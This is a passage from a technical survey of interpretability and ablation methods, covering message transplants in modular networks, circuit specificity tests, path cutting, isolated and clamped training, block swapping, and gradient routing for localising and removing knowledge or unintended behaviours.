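"Hospital" is the hybrid answer because it combines the holder from one input with the location from the other. An ordinary patching experiment would usually change only who holds the football, so Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, and relay and recombination would predict the same answer.

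Others had already used inputs on which competing explanations make different predictions, but He and Wu also calibrated the test on four small networks they had built, whose workings they knew. In two of these, the receiver's output stage receives only the source's message, so the source must have worked out the location. In the other two, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver looks up the location in its own table.

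All four networks answered all 1,024 test questions with the channel and failed without it. After the transplant, the relay networks gave the donor's answer every time, and the recombination networks gave the hybrid answer every time. These results show that the test works when one module clearly does the final step, but not how accurately it would measure a mixture of relay and recombination.

### What trained networks do with a message

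The main network in the study is a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads only records of who holds what, another reads only records of where people are, and the other two have no memory. For each token of the answer, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, they write messages, a learned weighting merges the messages into one broadcast, and all the modules receive it. The output stage can read the receiver but not the broadcast.

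He and Wu trained four such models, which together answered 2,006 of 2,048 questions that need both memories. Zeroing the broadcast lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 points on these questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that need only one memory. Transplanting a single message produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without a transplant. After a transplant, the models gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%.

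They also traced how the message acts inside the receiver, which queries its memory before it answers. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the query from the normal run, the receiver gave its original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Combining the normal message with the query that the transplant had caused reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The message therefore selects a record, and the location comes from the receiver's memory.

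Relay was unlikely in these models because the source cannot read the location records and could have learned the locations only from earlier broadcasts. This makes the 97% less surprising. He and Wu therefore trained eight more models in which either the source or the receiver reads both memories. These models also gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases, even though relay was easy for half of them.

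The same design can learn relay if the training data favour it. He and Wu trained two models whose sources read both memories. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records in every training question that needs both memories, so only the source could compute the answer. With intact records at test time, both models answered at least 510 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the channel. An ordinary patch moved both models to the donor's answer in all 512 cases. With donors that gave three distinct predictions, the model trained on scrambled records gave the donor's answer every time, and the other gave the hybrid answer every time.

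Relay also appeared in four further models trained with the receiver's records scrambled in only a quarter of these questions. These models gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. A diagram of the architecture therefore cannot show which module does the final step, because that depends on the training data.

A trained network can also answer without using its messages. In a related design, one module reads all the records, so it can link the facts by itself. Two such models answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu zeroed everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still right, and substituting a donor's broadcast changed none of the outputs.

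### When a second route hides the first

Zeroing the channel had almost no effect in those two models because the modules did not use it. The effect can also be small when modules do use the channel. He and Wu trained two models with an extra connection between the two readers. During training they zeroed the workspace on half the examples, so that the connection had to carry the information alone on those examples.

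| Right answers out of 512 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace zeroed | 342 | 357 |
| Extra connection zeroed | 363 | 366 |
| Both zeroed | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace message from a random input | 268 | 279 |

Zeroing the workspace lost only 22 and 6 answers in the two models. The models hardly need the workspace, but they do use it. Transplanting one workspace message changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

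The last row supports the same conclusion. A message from a random input may indicate the wrong person, which hurts performance only if the receiver uses the message. Such spoofing inflates a removal drop, but the damage is useful evidence when testing whether the network uses a pathway at all.

Transplants can also measure how much each of the two routes contributes. He and Wu transplanted the messages of three rounds through one route at a time. The two routes contributed almost equally in one model, while the workspace accounted for 64% of the effect in the other. In both models, restoring the receiver's query undid nearly all the changes that came through the extra connection. Restoring the query therefore shows where the receiver uses the information, but not which route carried it.

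### How much the receiver's memory allows

When the workspace is the only route between modules, we can put an upper limit on what the receiver could do alone. With the broadcast at zero, the receiver's query depends only on the question, the answer so far and its own state. The query can retrieve only the receiver's own records, which the network encodes separately from all the others. The network also chooses its words without randomness, so the complete answer is a fixed function of two things:

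answer with the channel off = F(question, receiver's memory)

Any two test cases with the same question and the same receiver's memory must therefore get the same answer. Suppose ten cases ask where the football is, and the receiver's records are identical in all ten. Jeff holds the football in five of them, Bill in three and Cara in two. The receiver's best policy is to give Jeff's location every time, which is right in five cases. Applying this to every group of matching cases gives

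memory-only ceiling = (1/n) × sum over groups of the number of cases with the group's most common right answer

where n is the total number of cases. The ceiling limits the receiver's standalone capability, because no amount of training could get more out of the same inputs. Computing it needs no new network, only a list of what the component can read.

He and Wu compared this kind of limit with the scores of four models trained on a quarter as much data as the main ones. The reference in the table is the expected score of the best possible predictor that sees only the question and the receiver's memory. They switched the channel off using zeros, a mean broadcast or a broadcast from a random input.

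| Right answers out of 512 | Intact | Channel off, lowest to highest | Memory-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A1 | 332 | 114–117 | 271 |
| Model A2 | 332 | 108–120 | 271 |
| Model B1 | 360 | 120–131 | 238 |
| Model B2 | 404 | 114–140 | 238 |

With the channel off, the models give 98 to 163 fewer correct answers than the receiver's memory would allow. An ablated score can therefore greatly understate how well a component could do with the information it has. This is probably because the receiver always had messages when it was trained on these questions, so it never had to learn the best guess without them.

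However, the gap may overstate how much ability the ablation hides. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would give 128 right answers, close to what the models score. The reference can exceed 128 only by using regularities in who holds what in the test worlds. Those worlds were new to the models, which may never have had a chance to learn these regularities. A receiver trained alone on the original training data might also score well below the reference.

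The ceiling also fails when information has a second route. The two models with the extra connection still gave about 350 right answers with the workspace at zero, because the connection delivered information from the other memory.

### Circuits that serve every task

In an ordinary transformer, every layer reads the same residual stream, so one component may supply something that all tasks need, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues filtered out. Comparing a task's circuit with a random set of components doesn't solve this problem, because the circuit can easily matter more than the random set without being specific to the task.

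Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a stricter comparison by removing the circuits of other tasks. They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, recipient naming, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. They calculated

specificity gap on task A = drop on A after removing A's circuit − average drop on A after removing the other five tasks' circuits

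For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the components and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these lists. They used two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's output between a clean and a corrupted input by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability, averaged over several points between the two inputs. RelP is similar but uses a modified gradient.

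The reuse column gives the share of an example's own list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units in the circuit | Ranking method | Specificity gap (points) | Median reuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5 |

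When EAP-IG is used to find circuits of whole heads or blocks, removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own. These results came from zero ablation, but mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 points for blocks. The RelP average combines a gap of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with gaps close to zero in the other three.

The circuits fail this comparison mainly because they share MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attend to the relevant words of the prompt in every task.

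The circuits are also so large that the comparison is insensitive to small differences. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical EAP-IG circuit contains more than 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits of that size must overlap heavily. Zeroing that many blocks probably leaves the model unable to do any task, in which case the gap would be close to zero even if the circuit contained a few specialised components.

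Li and Subramani ran a finer test that partly answers this objection. They kept only the components that appeared in every example's list, then divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive part generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as its own. For addition, removing the exclusive part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so specialised components seem to exist for some tasks.

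Two circuits may also look similar because the same ranking method produced them. The circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical sets. The average is only 0.23 for the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task.

Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific, as we would expect if different neurons in the same MLP block serve different tasks, but they describe a task poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, the list of neurons that matter for one example contains about 24,000, but the average task's circuit under EAP-IG has only about 2,200, so most of the neurons on the list are missing from the circuit.

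Li and Subramani found a clear case of this in the recipient-naming task, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many rarely active features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

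Testing unrelated tasks is a good way to check whether a component is specific to one task. It doesn't show whether the component contributes to that task, because a component that every task needs still contributes to each one.

### Cutting one path at a time

If a component affects the output by several routes, edge ablation can cut one and leave the others open. For example, the drop in performance from cutting only the path from C to D measures how much the network depends on what C sends to D.

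Cutting one path at a time can still miss redundancy. In the top line of the opening diagram, the network's accuracy stays at 100% if we cut either U → output or U → C alone. We have to cut both to see that everything depends on U. Trying all combinations soon becomes impossible. GPT-2-small has 24 stages, counting each attention layer as one, and a route from input to output can pass through or skip each stage, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes.

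Some newer designs make the paths easier to cut. In Block Attention Residuals, each layer receives a learned weighted average of the token embedding, the outputs of earlier blocks of layers and the current block's output so far, instead of the plain sum in a standard residual stream. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) cut these sources one at a time in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell on a simple lookup task.

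| Path | Average weight | Fall in log-probability when cut |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to MLP blocks | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current block to MLP blocks | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Older blocks to attention | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Current block to attention | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| Previous block to attention | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A path's weight is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. The MLP blocks give the current block more than twice the weight they give the embedding, but removing the embedding does five times as much damage. Javadov also points out that a path whose removal has no effect, such as the one from the previous block, may carry information that other paths can replace.

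The cutting method also complicates the comparison. Javadov sets one weight to zero and then rescales the rest so that they still add up to 1. Cutting a path with a weight of 0.60 therefore multiplies every other weight by 2.5. The measured effect combines the loss of one source with a stronger signal from the others.

### Controlling what a component can read

Another remedy is to change a component's inputs instead of its outputs. In the models where the source reads both memories, the source and the receiver each have a copy of the location records. He and Wu altered one copy at a time in 4,650 trials in which the change implied a new answer. The output matched the altered copy in 4,578 trials when they altered the receiver's copy, but in only 33 when they altered the source's. This test confirms recombination and doesn't require transplanting any messages.

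The method works because the network encodes each record separately and the experimenter knows which module reads each one. In an ordinary transformer, attention mixes information from different words in the first layer. After that, there is no simple way to change one component's input without changing the input to many others.

A transplant needs less control, because the experimenter only has to find a place where the message passes. He and Wu tried one on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first named an owner, then received a table of names and locker codes and had to find that owner's code. Transplanting the internal representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

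This effect is much weaker than the 97% in the purpose-built models, probably because the original name also affects the answer through other routes. After ablating what later positions could read from the name's position, 69 of 128 answers were still right, down from 100. In a network with many routes, the share of hybrid answers may therefore underestimate how often a component recombines information.

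Transplants in other studies often have no third possible answer that would distinguish looking up an answer from forwarding one. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small transformers on invented facts that they had to combine in two steps. In models that pass the text through the same layers several times and read a shared memory in between, Niu replaced the representation of the intermediate entity with one from another question. The models then gave the other question's answer in 92% to 99.5% of cases. But both questions ended with the same relation, so the answer would switch in the same way whether the model looked it up or forwarded it.

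Niu tried to rule out copying by swapping the intermediate entity while holding fixed the direction that encodes the final answer. The result did not predict how the models behaved when Niu edited their facts, so Niu treats it only as auxiliary evidence. The edits are more convincing because an edit aimed only at the intermediate entity gives later layers no final answer to forward, and they have to look it up. Niu rewrote one stored fact, as if changing the football's holder from Jeff to Bill, and checked whether the two-step answer changed to Bill's location. It did in 71% to 96% of cases in the two designs with a shared memory, in 4% to 30% in a looped design without one, and in at most 3% in an ordinary transformer.

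The cleanest way to avoid this confound is to build a network in which every route is known. The main models in the workspace study need two restrictions for this. Each reader has only its own memory, so a question about both kinds of fact requires a message, and the output stage cannot read the broadcast directly. The single-reader models lacked both restrictions, and their broadcast went almost unused. Networks with known routes make the memory-only ceiling exact, but so far the evidence for them comes from models with a few million parameters answering questions about invented worlds.

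## Training a component alone, or holding others fixed during training

Removals, isolation runs and transplants all test the weights that one training run happened to produce. They can't show what a component would have learned if the others had been absent or had already worked. The spectrogram branch of the heart-sound classifier, for example, was useless after joint training but did well when Khan and colleagues trained it alone. To find such differences, experimenters have to do more training, and there are four ways to do it.

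| Design | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Train alone | Trains the component from random weights, without the others | Could this design learn the task from its own inputs? |
| Train without | Trains the others from random weights, without the component | Could the others learn to manage? |
| Retrain after isolation | Switches the others off in a finished network and trains the component a little more | How close is it to doing the task now? |
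| Clamp the others | Supplies the others' outputs at every step while the component trains | How does it learn when its partners already work? |

In a network with only two components, training without one is the same as training the other alone.

### Eight heads, one at a time

A small transformer illustrates two of these designs. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so in "A 0 B 1 A" it predicts "0". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position.

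In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Each example shows two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the network has to label the third. The labels change at random between examples, so memorising them doesn't help. Accuracy first stalls at about 50%, because the network only chooses between the two labels shown. It then jumps to 99.99% as induction heads form in the second layer.

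In the trained network, removing Head 3 from the second layer lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, and removing any other head in that layer made almost no difference. Yet several heads did well when they were the only one active in that layer, and Head 3 reached 98% accuracy.

Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, although the task doesn't require them. Each head still trained alongside the complete first layer, so it was alone only within the second layer.

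Head 3 learned fastest alone and emerged first in the full network. Head 1 was third slowest alone but emerged second, perhaps because Head 3 was already there. Other components can evidently help a component learn as well as hold it back, so a component's result when trained alone is not an upper limit on what it can do in the full network.

### Clamping the partners

The sudden jump in accuracy also occurs with Head 3 alone, so the number of heads can't explain it. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which overwrites chosen activations with ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learns. They took the idea from optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons in a living brain.

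They motivate it with a toy model, simplified here from vectors to single numbers. Let a, b and c stand for three parts of a circuit, each with a correct value of 1, and let the loss be

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate (1 − abc) · bc, so a hardly moves while b and c are small. Suppose every unclamped part starts at 0.01.

| Parts clamped at 1 | Starting rate of a | Time for a to reach 0.9 |
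|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 99.5 |
| c | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| b and c | 0.99 | 2.3 |

In the first two cases, the loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. With both partners clamped, it falls smoothly from the first step. A smooth curve suggests that the part still being trained contains no smaller parts that depend on one another to start learning.

Singh and colleagues applied this test to the transformer, with Head 3 as the only second-layer head.

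| What they supplied | What was left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The complete previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| The complete match | Copying the label to the output | Smooth |
| The copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
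| The previous-token step and the copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump. One records the previous token, one matches the current image to the earlier one, and one copies the label. Most earlier work had focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

Which subcircuit delays the others depends on the data, so the experiments do not establish a fixed order of formation. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels made copying take much longer to learn, without slowing matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network.

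Training the network normally, saving checkpoints, and supplying ideal partners only during testing takes less compute, but it gives a different answer. In the toy model, a has reached only 0.02 by time 50, so a test with b and c set to 1 would show almost no progress, although a needs only 2.3 units of time to learn when its partners work throughout training. In the transformer, copying seemed to appear suddenly in the checkpoint test, whereas clamping showed that it is learned smoothly. Isolation scores from successive checkpoints show when a component learned alongside the others, which may not indicate how hard its own part of the task is.

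Clamping can also change the task. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token step, they kept its output separate from the rest of the residual stream, which made the second layer's task a little easier. Forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, probably because some of them normally help with copying.

### Why fixed weights are a poor clamp

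A simpler way to supply a working first layer is to freeze one from a trained network. Singh and colleagues tried this with first layers from three training runs, all of which had learned the previous-token step. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a run with the same starting weights as its own. Each first layer writes the information into different directions of the residual stream, and the starting weights influence which directions a second layer reads most easily. Training a component with frozen partners from another run therefore partly measures how well the starting weights of the two runs match.

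*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by combining layers from different checkpoints of a single run. After the initial jump, replacing the second layer with its final version made little difference to the network's behaviour. But the first layer kept changing, and the same induction heads became part of a different strategy for solving the task. A component's function can evidently change while its own weights stay almost the same.

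*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that chance can determine which head learns a feature, using a model with three heads that could each learn any of three features. A head's contribution to a feature is a product of its parameters, o · v · tanh(q · k), so it grows slowly while the parameters are small, as in the toy model. If training starts from sufficiently small random weights, then for each feature, one head ends up contributing nearly all of it. Removing that head would delete the feature, even though either of the other heads could have learned it. Real networks need not follow this pattern, since the transformer in the induction-head study developed several strong heads for the same job.

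### A reference for behaviour without competition

Researchers who study modality competition have used components trained alone as references since at least 2023. That year, Li, Li and colleagues defined a "mono-modal concept" in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* as how a network would process one type of input without competition from another. If the network has separate branches whose outputs it adds, they train one branch alone with its usual settings. If it mixes the inputs early, they train the complete network with the other input set to zero throughout.

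Their results on CREMA-D, video clips of actors expressing six emotions, show a large difference for the visual branch:

| Accuracy (%) | Audio | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 62.6 | 75.9 | – |
| Ordinary joint training | 57.1 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Joint training with adjusted gradients | 48.6 | 57.9 | 78.5 |

Guessing would score about 17%, so the visual branch was nearly useless after joint training. The reference shows that neither the video nor the branch's design caused its poor performance.

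Li and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the joint network's last features to the outputs of the branch trained alone. Their measure of competition is the share of variance that the map fails to explain, from 0 to 1. It was 0.76 for the visual input and 0.46 for the audio. Adjusting the gradients raised the audio value to 0.66, while the network's accuracy rose by 17 points. So a high value means that the joint network differs from the branch trained alone, but does not always mean that it performs worse.

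The single-input scores inside the joint network need some care too. With f as the network's output, Li and colleagues define its response to audio as

½ [ f(audio, video) − f(0, video) + f(audio, 0) ]

If the network adds the outputs of separate audio and video branches, the adjustment cancels the video's contribution and leaves only the audio branch's output plus a constant. If the network mixes the inputs early, some of the video's contribution may remain. One such network scored 76.5% for "audio" after the adjustment, compared with 61.3% for the reference trained alone. Some of that gain may come from the video.

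### Training one branch after the other

Stepwise training is a compromise between training a branch alone and training all branches together. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, Li and Su (2026) used it to train a two-branch network on microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that a network has to process them as thousands of small patches. One branch measures how common each type of patch is. The other, a graph network, links neighbouring patches so it can use their arrangement.

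Li and Su trained the counting branch first and froze it. They then trained the graph branch on the sum of the two branches' outputs, with an extra loss that penalises the graph branch if its features barely change when the patches' positions are shuffled.

In an artificial test, every example contained the same digits, and the answer depended only on whether five of them were close together. The network's AUC was 0.684 after joint training and 0.987 after stepwise training. This is strong evidence that the graph branch can learn arrangement and that joint training hindered it. But counting digits didn't help in this test, so the frozen branch contributed nothing useful and the graph branch was in effect training alone.

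Experiments on real slides test what happens when the other branch is useful. They use PANDA, a collection of prostate slides, and TCGA-BRCA, a collection of breast cancer slides.

| AUC | PANDA | TCGA-BRCA |
|---|---|---|
| Counting branch alone | 0.903 | 0.949 |
| Graph branch alone | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| Joint training | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| Stepwise training | 0.943 | 0.984 |
| Stepwise training without the shuffling loss | 0.915 | 0.976 |

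Stepwise training does best with the shuffling loss. Without that loss, it does worse than joint training on PANDA and no better on TCGA-BRCA, so freezing the counting branch is not enough. Freezing stops the counting branch from also fitting the remaining errors, but it does not make those errors larger. On slides that the frozen branch already classifies correctly and confidently, the shared error signal is still close to zero, so the graph branch has little to learn from.

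Li and Su found that the graph branch's gradient grew again after the freeze, but shrank again if they removed the shuffling loss. That loss adds its own gradient, which doesn't depend on how many answers are already right, so it may account for much of the increase. Training each branch separately before combining them, as Khan and colleagues did, avoids the difficulty.

### Swapping blocks trained on different data

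Instead of having their outputs clamped at ideal values, the partners can keep learning, but from different data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) used this method in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* to find where image classifiers learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. In one experiment, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each training image. The digit almost always matched the image's class in the skewed data and was random in the clean data.

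In one experiment, researchers divided each classifier into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel, one on clean images and one on skewed images. After every training step, they overwrote some blocks of one copy with the corresponding blocks from the other. All the blocks were therefore trained on the same amount of data and could adapt to their neighbours throughout training, which they can't do if an experimenter joins two networks that have already been trained.

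Training DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on skewed data raised its error on clean test images from 3.4% to 17.5%. The table gives each block's share of that 14.1-point increase, measured in two ways.

| Share of the extra error (%) | Block 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed when this block comes from the clean network and the others learn from skewed data | 0.1 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 0.1 | 150.8 |
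| Added when this block comes from the skewed network and the others learn from clean data | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 3.3 |

These are the removal drop and the isolation gain, measured for a shortcut instead of a skill. Making block 4 clean removes nearly half of the extra error, but making it the only skewed block adds almost none. The shortcut behaves like an AND gate that requires several blocks together, so no list of single-block scores can correctly divide it among them.

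Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore also changed the blocks cumulatively, starting from the input. When the first three blocks came from the clean network and the rest learned from skewed images, about 81% of the extra error disappeared, which suggests that the first three blocks normally pass the digit on. They also kept the first five blocks of the skewed network and trained a final layer on top of them with clean images, which removed about 80% of the extra error. Those five blocks had therefore kept most of the information about the real object, but the skewed network's own final layer had not used it. The 0.1% for block 6 in the table comes from a different arrangement, in which the final layer learned inside the clean network and the five blocks before it learned from skewed images.

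### Reading a small training comparison

Papers on new architectures often compare retrained designs, and one small study shows how much one can conclude from such comparisons. In *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, Koutsiaris (2026) combined a memory-saving form of attention with a state-space branch in every layer. He trained five variants once each, for 4,000 steps.

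| Variant | Feed-forward part | Active parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | Experts | 177 | 315 |
| State-space only | Experts | 203 | 239 |
| Both | Experts | 217 | 240 |
| Both | Dense | 171 | 231 |
| Standard transformer | Dense | 117 | 263 |

The first three variants are the ones to compare because they have the same kind of feed-forward part. Leaving out the state-space branch raises perplexity by 75, while leaving out attention lowers it by 1. The state-space branch seems to matter more in this design, which agrees with what Borobia and colleagues found when they removed each path from a trained Falcon-H1.

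With only one run per variant, we don't know how much perplexity varies between random seeds. The gap of 75 is probably too large to be due to chance. The scores of 231, 239 and 240 are so close that another seed could easily change their order.

The state-space variant has 26 million more active parameters than the attention variant, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the standard transformer is much smaller than the attention variant and still beats it by 52. The standard transformer also uses attention, so the 315 may reflect a weakness of this attention design, or of its combination with the experts, rather than of attention in general.

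The best hybrid differs from the other hybrid in its feed-forward part. One uses experts whose weights can take only three values, and the other uses a dense version with ordinary weights. The gap of 9 is therefore not evidence about attention or state-space branches. The comparison of 231 with 239 also doesn't show that adding attention helps, because no variant combines a state-space branch alone with a dense feed-forward part.

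Koutsiaris acknowledges these limits and adds that the test text may overlap with the training text, which makes the absolute scores less reliable than the comparison. The training was also short, and a component that seems useless after 4,000 steps could become useful later. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the induction heads had no visible effect for a long time and then greatly improved the network's accuracy.

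The scores also don't show what attention does inside the hybrid. Perplexities of 239 without attention and 240 with it could mean that the attention branch contributes nothing, or that it does something useful that the state-space branch learns to do when the model is trained without attention. Only ablating attention in the trained hybrid could distinguish the two.

### Recovery after damage

Retraining a damaged network takes much less computation than training a new one, but the result is harder to interpret. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters (the feature detectors of an image network) from one of the two most sensitive layers of VGG-19. They froze the layers preceding the damaged one and retrained the rest. One pass through the training images brought the network back to within 1 point of its original top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class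 is among the network's five best guesses. They then repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and the network still recovered to within 4 points of its original accuracy.

The surviving filters may have contained the necessary information all along, so that later layers only had to learn to use it, or the network may have learned new information during retraining. A single pass covers 1.2 million labelled images, which is enough to teach a network a good deal. Meyes and colleagues report no comparison that would separate these explanations. The size of the initial drop doesn't help much either, because in one layer it varied by up to 30 points between runs with little effect on the recovery.

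The same ambiguity affects a component that an experimenter isolates and then retrains. The experimenter can reduce it by varying the amount of retraining data and by training an untrained copy of the component on the same data in the same surroundings.

| Retraining examples | P (%) | Q (%) | Untrained copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 88 | 55 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 91 | 90 |

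After 10,000 examples, P, Q and the untrained copy have all learned the task, so their performance at that point doesn't show what P or Q could do before training. After 100 examples, Q is no better than the untrained copy, but P is far ahead of it, so P's existing weights must have given it an advantage.

The advantage may still not come from a hidden ability to do this task. Training on almost any images produces edge detectors that make later image tasks easier to learn. A copy trained on an unrelated task is therefore a useful third comparison. The experimenter should also limit which weights can change, because retraining all of them can replace what they wanted to measure.

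### Choosing where the network learns something

In the designs so far, experimenters find out where training has put a capability, or where it could have put one. They can also choose the place in advance. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that controls which data can change which part of a network. For an activation h and a mask m between 0 and 1, a routed layer can compute

h′ = m · h + (1 − m) · stop-gradient(h)

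The value of h′ always equals h, so the forward pass doesn't change. During backpropagation, the gradient through h is multiplied by m. When m = 0 for an example, that gradient is zero and cannot change the weights that produced h. To make a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject removable, an engineer could set m to 0 outside a chosen region whenever the text concerns that subject, then remove the region after training.

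*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the original version of the mask still lets the masked data update the weights that carry an MLP's activity back to the residual stream. It compares several ways of masking in language models by how much unwanted knowledge each removes and how much other knowledge it keeps. Its own method, SGTM, gave a better trade-off than the original. The original did about as well as a simple filter on the training data but used computation much less efficiently, ending with roughly the loss that the filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

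*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The model has two small sets of added weights, called the "retain" and "forget" adapters. When a detector flags an attempt as unintended behaviour, the method blocks the update to the retain adapter and doubles the update to the forget adapter, so that the overall strength of the update stays about the same. Switching off the forget adapter should then remove the behaviour. The method depends on the detector, because unintended behaviour that it misses can update both adapters.

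The training objective also covers attempts that the model makes with only the retain adapter, so the network can learn to work without the forget adapter. Most ablations put a network in an unfamiliar state, but switching off the forget adapter need not do so. This makes the drop in performance when the adapter is removed easier to interpret. However, the drop shows where the routing put a capability, and an ordinary network with the same design may have put it somewhere else.
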